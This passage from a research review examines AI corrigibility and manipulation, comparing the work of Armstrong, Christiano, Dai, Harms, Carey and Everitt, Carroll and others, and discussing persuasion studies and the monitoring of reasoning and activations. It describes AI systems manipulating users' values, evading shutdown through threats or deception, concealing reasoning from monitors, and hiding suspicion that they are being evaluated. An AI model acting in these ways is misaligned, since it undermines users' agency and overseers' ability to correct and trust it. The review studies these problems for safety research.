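Wei Dai raised a related problem involving an entirely honest AI. The AI tells the user that, as far as it understands moral philosophy, he should probably value X, and it offers to go through the best arguments for and against. But its understanding is biased because it overrates certain kinds of argument, and its efforts to present the arguments clearly also make them very convincing. The user asks many questions, gets honest answers, detects nothing wrong and ends up with a mistaken value. This AI would pass Christiano's check and probably Shah's motive test.

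Dai asked whether such an AI should be corrigible to the original user or to the current one, whose values it has changed. If it serves the original user, corrigibility has no basin of attraction, because once the AI has persuaded him of something wrong, nothing pulls it back towards what he used to believe. If it serves the current user, there may be a basin, but the AI can move it by changing his values.

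Christiano chose the current user. He agreed that the AI could move the basin, as could the user or anything else in the world. He wanted the AI to influence the user's values in the way the user wants, so that people would be no worse off than if they had reflected normally. He expected a corrigible AI to be as cautious as its users about irreversible commitments, but he wasn't hoping for it to eliminate moral error.

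Dai doubted that this was enough. Small errors in the AI's understanding of how someone wants his values to change could snowball, and caution about values might not work well if other areas of thought were advancing very fast. A user might also have only a vague idea of how he wants his values to change, in which case the AI's own tendencies would largely decide the matter. That last worry is close to Armstrong's third step, but Dai drew a more limited conclusion from it, listing three problems that seemed separate from making an AI corrigible:

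- protecting people from drift in their values caused by AI
- deciding what an AI should do when its user has little idea how he wants his values to change
- getting AI to give competent help with moral questions

Christiano agreed with all of this, and agreed that naming these problems makes it clearer what corrigibility alone can and can't solve. He considered the problems significantly lower priorities than corrigibility, and suggested that changes in work, schooling, family life and religion over the last few centuries may have altered people's values, in ways they didn't endorse, more than AI will. Dai expected AI to have a much greater effect than earlier communications technology, because AI systems would come to mediate most or all interactions between people.

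The second problem on Dai's list covers the charity lesson, so Christiano concedes that corrigibility doesn't determine which lesson the AI should give. He treats this as a further problem for a corrigible AI, whereas Armstrong took it as a reason to doubt that corrigibility has a definite meaning.

### Harms and active help

Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, discusses manipulation in a 2024 sequence of posts arguing that corrigibility should be an AI's only goal. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) proposes the same goal for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most current AI systems.

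For Harms, a corrigible agent reliably works to give its principal the power to correct, as the principal sees fit, any faults in how it is built, how it thinks and what it does. He thinks aiming for a passive agent won't work, because an agent that merely permits correction won't repair a broken stop button or volunteer what people need to know. He wants one that helps the principal choose freely whether to change it or shut it down. Such an agent may sometimes be right to abstain, but it can't rely mainly on abstaining to avoid manipulation.

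Harms approaches manipulation through the example of a robot on a grid. A person walks around the grid planting flags on arbitrary tiles, so any tile the robot occupies might be one the person wants. If the robot stays where it started, it can't fairly be said to obstruct anyone. Once it moves for other reasons, it has to guess where the person is going and keep out of the way. Harms treats conversation similarly. Lies can obstruct someone's thinking, and so can true statements that distract them from what they were trying to consider. An agent that speaks therefore has to work out what the other person is trying to think about and at least avoid making that harder.

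Harms uses "manipulation" roughly as a synonym for disempowerment, and he applies the word even when the person benefits. He imagines Cora, a corrigible agent whose principal, Prince, gets drunk every Friday. Cora could drug him to change this, and expects that he would approve afterwards. Instead she explains her concern, and he carries on drinking. On this view, the fifth step of Armstrong's argument is wrong because foreseeing an influence doesn't make it disempowering. But Harms doesn't say exactly where the boundary lies. He leaves open whether an AI manipulates someone if it only gives him relevant facts, knowing very well what he will then decide.

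Harms also independently describes a problem much like the Petrov problem. Suppose a principal orders an AI to shut down, and the AI can check that it has understood in several reasonable-looking ways. The principal will cancel the order after some of these checks but not after others. Harms argues from this that obedience alone doesn't rule out manipulation, since the order doesn't specify how to check. He would rely on the AI having a dominant desire to avoid manipulating people, but that desire can guide its choice of wording only if it can tell which wordings are manipulative.

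Harms's attempt to measure manipulation formally ran into this problem. Part of his measure penalises an AI for moving the principal's values away from what they would have been had it done nothing. Harms recognised that this would discourage even a talk about the history of philosophy that the principal would welcome. A commenter pointed out that it would also stop the AI from defending the principal against manipulation by others. Harms agreed and thought the problem was worse, since the AI might itself manipulate the principal into holding the values those others would have given him. He called his published version obviously inadequate. He also conceded that the AI would need at least a rough understanding of human values to avoid disrupting them, though he still thought corrigibility spared designers from having to understand those values in advance. This partly concedes Armstrong's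 claim that corrigibility requires value learning, but a rough understanding is much less than the "almost all the work" Armstrong had in mind.

In 2025 Harms reported a more serious fault, in the part of the measure that represents the principal's power. In simplified form it is

power = average of v(f(v′, v)) − v(f(v′, v′)).

Here v and v′ are two sets of values drawn independently from the same distribution. The function f gives the world the AI brings about, depending on the values a person really has (listed first) and the values their actions express (listed second). The formula uses v to score both worlds. It is meant to measure how much better the outcome is, according to v, when someone acts on v than when they act on other values.

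To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose people are equally likely to want a park or a library. They score 10 for getting the one they want, 0 for getting the other and −100 for a ruined world. One AI builds whichever one people's actions indicate they want. A second AI does the same when their actions don't match their real values, but ruins the world when their actions do match.

| | v and v′ differ | v and v′ match | Average |
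|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient AI | 10 − 0 = 10 | 0 | 5 |
| AI that ruins the world when actions match values | 10 − (−100) = 110 | 0 | 55 |

The measure strongly favours the second AI. Real people's actions usually match their values, so that AI would usually ruin the world. Harms considered dropping the subtracted term, but then an AI with ambiguous instructions might accumulate power until someone clarified them. He kept the formula only as a "cautionary tale" and told readers not to trust his mathematics, which, as far as he knew, no other MIRI researcher had seriously checked.

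Harms also became less confident about the basin of attraction. In *0. CAST* (2024), his overview of the sequence, he had hoped that careful training could turn shallow corrigibility into deep corrigibility, though he allowed that an almost-corrigible AI might drift away from it. He now stressed that two AIs with similar degrees of corrigibility may have very different internal designs, so the next improvement could require building an almost entirely new mind. Developers might also remove the visible signs of a flaw without fixing the flaw itself. He still considered corrigibility a more promising target than full alignment with human values.

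Harms never answered Armstrong's objection in detail. He had read three of Armstrong's essays and listed them in his sequence, but he told a reader that they didn't seem "central/foundational/evergreen enough" to warrant a full response, and offered to discuss any particular idea he had missed. Another reader asked how he would teach an AI not to manipulate people, given how unclear human values are. Harms proposed starting with conservative, uncontroversial examples from a narrow set of tasks. Developers would try to identify every form manipulation could take in those tasks, train the AI to be passive everywhere else, and then gradually widen what it may do. So at first, even Harms's AI would be passive when given an unfamiliar request such as the billionaire's.

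## Where the two sides part, and what the evidence shows

Armstrong and his critics disagree about whether a powerful AI can influence people without manipulating them, and how much help it could still give if it avoided manipulation. In practice, the answer also depends on how easily an AI can change people's values and whether anyone can check why it acted as it did.

### Influence without a motive

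Shah and Armstrong, in his later work, both want an AI that may affect people's values but doesn't try to. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turns this idea into a training method. One of its main examples is a recommendation system, which can do well by making users' tastes more predictable instead of catering to the tastes they already have. The method removes the system's incentive to control tastes at all, so that nobody has to specify which tastes users should have.

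Farquhar and his co-authors call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and if deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A person's preferences are an example. Let Z stand for the delicate part, a for an action the AI is considering and ā for a default action. The AI then maximises

the expected return from taking a, calculated as if Z had developed as it would have under ā.

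The objective is path-specific, meaning it counts an action's effects along some causal paths but excludes those that run through Z. The AI therefore gets no credit for anything it achieves by changing Z.

In a toy example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns it a reward of 1. The short route would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent does so. An agent with a path-specific objective values the short route as if the person were still standing there, so it gains nothing by pushing them and takes the long route. It still takes the short route if the person ends up in the river for some other reason.

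*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) gives a formal account of intention based on motive. An agent intentionally causes an outcome only if the outcome helps it gain utility, which requires a causal path from its decision through the outcome to its utility. Cutting that path removes the intention even if the outcome still happens. So in a mathematical model, an agent can influence someone without intending to.

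The separation gives people only limited protection, as a simulated recommendation system shows. The simulation had ten types of user and ten types of article, and users became more interested in whatever they were shown. Path-specific objectives slowed but did not stop the drift in users' preferences, without meaningfully reducing accuracy. Some drift occurred even when the recommendations were completely random, and accurate recommendations sped it up because they showed people the same topics more often.

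Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive is safe only if the delicate part is also stable, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure but survives fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically while others try to influence them in many directions. But the content a user finds most interesting might happen to radicalise him. They consider stability hard to prove.

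The scenario all but describes the billionaire's ideas about charity as unstable. He also wants the lesson to change them, which causes a different problem. If a designer treats all the billionaire's views as delicate, the AI scores each lesson as if he had learned nothing from it, so it has no reason to prefer a good lesson to a bad one. The designer could instead treat only the billionaire's values as delicate and let corrections to his factual beliefs count toward the AI's score. That might work for a manual on detection faults, but a lesson on what makes a charity good is largely about values.

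Carey and Everitt approach improper influence through its effect on one decision, whether to shut the AI down. They set three requirements:

- **Obedience:** the AI shuts down whenever the person tells it to.
- **Vigilance:** the person requests shutdown whenever, given what they know, letting the AI continue has lower expected utility than stopping it.
- **Caution:** shutting the AI down leaves the person with an expected utility of at least zero, where zero is a neutral level.

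An AI that is obedient and cautious, and that ensures the person is vigilant, provably gives the person non-negative expected utility. Caution stops the AI from making itself indispensable. The vigilance requirement stops it from using threats, deception or silence to avoid a shutdown the person needs.

This outcome test checks only whether people ask for a shutdown when they should. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that the test permits other manipulation. An AI could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, and a vigilant person would let it continue because the benefits outweighed the harm. It could even manipulate someone into being vigilant. Carey and Everitt prefer to define the property by behaviour, partly because behaviour is easier to test than intentions.

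They also show why good outcomes alone don't amount to control. In their example, a chatbot manipulates its user's instruction, works out what he really wants, and then does the opposite of what he said. It shuts down exactly when it should, but it would fail him if he simply wanted it to obey.

Vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true utility function, and Carey and Everitt point out that anyone who had this function could build an AI to maximise it. Armstrong had reached much the same dilemma in April 2018. Carey and Everitt hope that debate between AI advisers, or tools for detecting lies, can ensure something close to vigilance without full knowledge of human values. But the billionaire may have no single true utility function to approximate.

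A long trial could measure how well removing an assistant's motive to manipulate its users protects them. Researchers could randomly assign people to an ordinary assistant, one with a path-specific objective, or no assistant, and compare their values a year later. If values had changed by similar amounts in the first two groups, Armstrong's critics could still say that the assistant with the path-specific objective had manipulated nobody, but its users would have little reason to feel safer than users of the ordinary one.

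### Whose preferences count

Armstrong doubted that an AI could avoid manipulation without giving up action. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to examine this doubt. The usual model of a decision-making AI has a set of states, a set of actions, rules for how actions change the state, and one fixed reward function. The paper replaces the fixed function with a family of functions R_θ, where θ represents a person's current cognitive state, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the rest of the world.

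The same action can score well under one θ and badly under another. Carroll and his co-authors call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every θ the person could reach. Someone then has to choose which θ to judge the policies by.

In their main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. As he is now, he scores this at −100 each time. As a conspiracy theorist he would score it at +100. Over ten steps, always showing him the theories gives these totals:

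| Whose evaluation counts | Total for always showing them | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is at each step | −100 + 9 × 100 = 800 | Always shows them |
| Bob as he was at the start | 10 × −100 = −1,000 | Never shows them |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | 10 × 100 = 1,000 | Always shows them |

Recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time implicitly use the first rule, since each click reflects the user's state at that moment. The second rule looks better here, but if Bob had already been a conspiracy theorist, it would have kept him one. A therapy chatbot that used the second rule might keep encouraging a patient's unhealthy thought patterns because he endorsed them when he signed up, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

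Carroll and colleagues compare eight such notions of alignment, including one of their own that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. They find that each either leads to undesirable influence or is so risk-averse that inaction is the only optimal behaviour in many settings. The second failure is close to the one Armstrong feared from abstention.

The paper compares only eight rules, so it can't rule out that another would work, and it concludes only that a straightforward solution may not exist. But it also contains a more general reason for pessimism. The same mathematics can describe different stories about Bob, and in some of them the influence seems desirable. For example, Bob might dislike opera, but would love it once he knew it and would be sorry to have missed it. If the numbers are the same, any rule that considers only rewards and transitions has to treat opera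 and conspiracy theories alike, so a rule that keeps Bob away from conspiracy theories also keeps him away from opera.

This applies to every rule that judges influence only by what people want before and after it, so the finding is strong evidence against such rules. Christiano's process test also considers how the AI changed Bob's mind and whether he endorses being changed in that way, and a rule that uses such information could avoid the problem. The finding is therefore much weaker evidence against Christiano.

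The eight notions also try to identify the best policy, whereas Shah only needed to know which lessons were acceptable. Carroll and his co-authors are cautiously optimistic for a similar reason. People manage to help one another in ways they consider acceptable without a theory of whose preferences should count when someone changes.

How much usefulness an AI would lose by abstaining depends on how many real requests resemble Bob's case. Researchers could sample requests for advice and ask people, before and after they receive it, whether they approve of how it influences them. Armstrong's doubt would be justified if, for a large share of requests, the before and after answers conflicted no matter which useful reply the AI gave.

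### Changing an opinion and changing a value

Experiments show that conversational AI can change people's opinions. The largest, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025), involved 76,977 British participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The most persuasive set-up moved participants' agreement with a political position by an average of about 16 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, one of the models, 36 to 42 per cent of the immediate effect remained.

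Training a model to persuade increased its persuasiveness by up to 51 per cent, and instructing it how to persuade increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring arguments to the individual made little difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. Much of this influence would therefore fail Christiano's process test, even without a theory of values.

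In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment in which 2,190 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with an AI that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. The AI steered people towards a particular conclusion, but mostly by giving them evidence, and few people would call that manipulation.

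These experiments support Armstrong's premise that an AI can influence people substantially, but they are weaker evidence on whether values are malleable. A participant who changes his mind about a tax may have learned something about its effects without wanting anything different. The experiments also instructed the AI to persuade, whereas Armstrong's valet cannot avoid shaping his employer's values even if he has no position to defend. Opinions that move most of the way back within a month are also more stable than the billionaire's ideas about charity.

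Evidence from ordinary use bears more directly on values. In January 2026 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues published an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. They looked for exchanges that risked distorting users' picture of reality, leading them to value judgements not authentically their own, or getting them to act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one conversation in a thousand, though rates were higher for personal subjects such as relationships. Users tended to rate the riskier conversations more favourably, which is a problem for any test that relies on people's immediate approval. The study measured only the potential for harm in single conversations, so it does not show whether anyone's values later changed.

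Researchers could test the charity case directly by giving people with undeveloped views one of several accurate and balanced lessons on what makes a charity good. Months later, they would ask the participants to choose among unfamiliar charities and explain their criteria. If people who had taken different lessons used much the same criteria, their values would have been less open than Armstrong supposed. Lasting differences between the groups would support him, especially if all the participants still approved of the lesson they had received.

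### Checking the AI's reasons

Christiano proposed asking an AI what it was trying to achieve, and Armstrong replied that the AI could easily mislead someone with truthful answers. Researchers can now compare such answers with the reasoning that many models write out before they act. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) recommend monitoring this reasoning for signs that a model intends to misbehave. They call the method promising but imperfect, and warn that it may be fragile.

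There are signs that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He adds that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models like these might work out how each lesson would affect the billionaire without writing this down.

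The alternative is to examine a model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between reading a text and producing a reply. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being faithful or easy to interpret, though they became more informative during training in all three Claude models tested.

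Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The researchers confirmed their findings with independent methods, which is necessary because the descriptions can contain false claims. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, notes this problem and also warns that rewarding a model for harmless-looking descriptions could teach it to satisfy whoever reads them.

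Lindsey says the concern about written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy techniques that monitor activations directly. The UK's AI Security Institute is cautious about monitoring in general. Its *Technical primer* (2026) says the limits of many techniques are poorly understood and warns that some of the most useful could degrade as AI develops.

It is also easier to discover that a model suspects a test than to discover why it gave a particular lesson. In Armstrong's argument, the AI foresees the effect of every lesson, so even a perfect translation of its activations would contain the prediction that the billionaire will come to favour animal charities, whether or not the AI wanted that result. A monitor has to establish whether the prediction affected the AI's choice of lesson.

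To test whether the AI chose a lesson for its effect on the billionaire's giving, experimenters could try changing only the effect it predicts. They might lead it to expect that the same lesson would make him favour medical charities instead. If it still chose that lesson, its choice probably didn't depend on which charities he would favour. Consistent results across many subjects, including cases where the AI had something to gain, would make Shah's motive test usable. The experiment would not detect Wei Dai's honest but biased adviser, whose motives are good.

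A process test needs a standard for good influence and a way to check whether influence meets it. The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 contains such a standard. It tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or otherwise bypass people's rational agency, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It also says that something has probably gone wrong if Claude is influencing someone in a way it would not be comfortable disclosing. This standard most resembles the process test because it concerns how Claude influences people rather than the result. Several of the charity lessons could meet it, and Claude would be free to give any of those.

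*Legitimate Deliberation* (2025), an essay on LessWrong, proposes legitimate reasoning as a target for AI alignment in general. It describes a hypothetical AI that fully accepts whatever its future training will teach it. If this AI can predict that people will tell it that it should have shut down, it shuts down now. But because it treats all feedback as equally good, it might also manipulate people into approving of the manipulation. The essay proposes that the AI accept feedback only to the extent that it is legitimate, which excludes feedback the AI obtained by manipulating people.

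The essay lists dozens of features that might count towards legitimacy, including valid logic, credible assumptions and reasoning that nobody has steered towards a chosen conclusion, without giving a simple definition. According to the essay, AI systems would learn the concept gradually, with human help, but ruling out many methods of manipulation while missing some could easily be catastrophic. One commenter objected that people hold conflicting notions of legitimacy, which can lead to different and mutually disagreeable results. Armstrong had made nearly the same objection to Christiano in 2018.

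Researchers could test that objection by showing the same recorded lessons to people who disagree about which charities are best, and asking them which lessons were manipulative. Strong agreement would mean that standards of good influence are more settled than the values they protect, as Christiano assumed and as Armstrong partly conceded in 2019. If people tended to call a lesson manipulative when it favoured charities they disliked, a process test would depend on the same unsettled values it was supposed to avoid.
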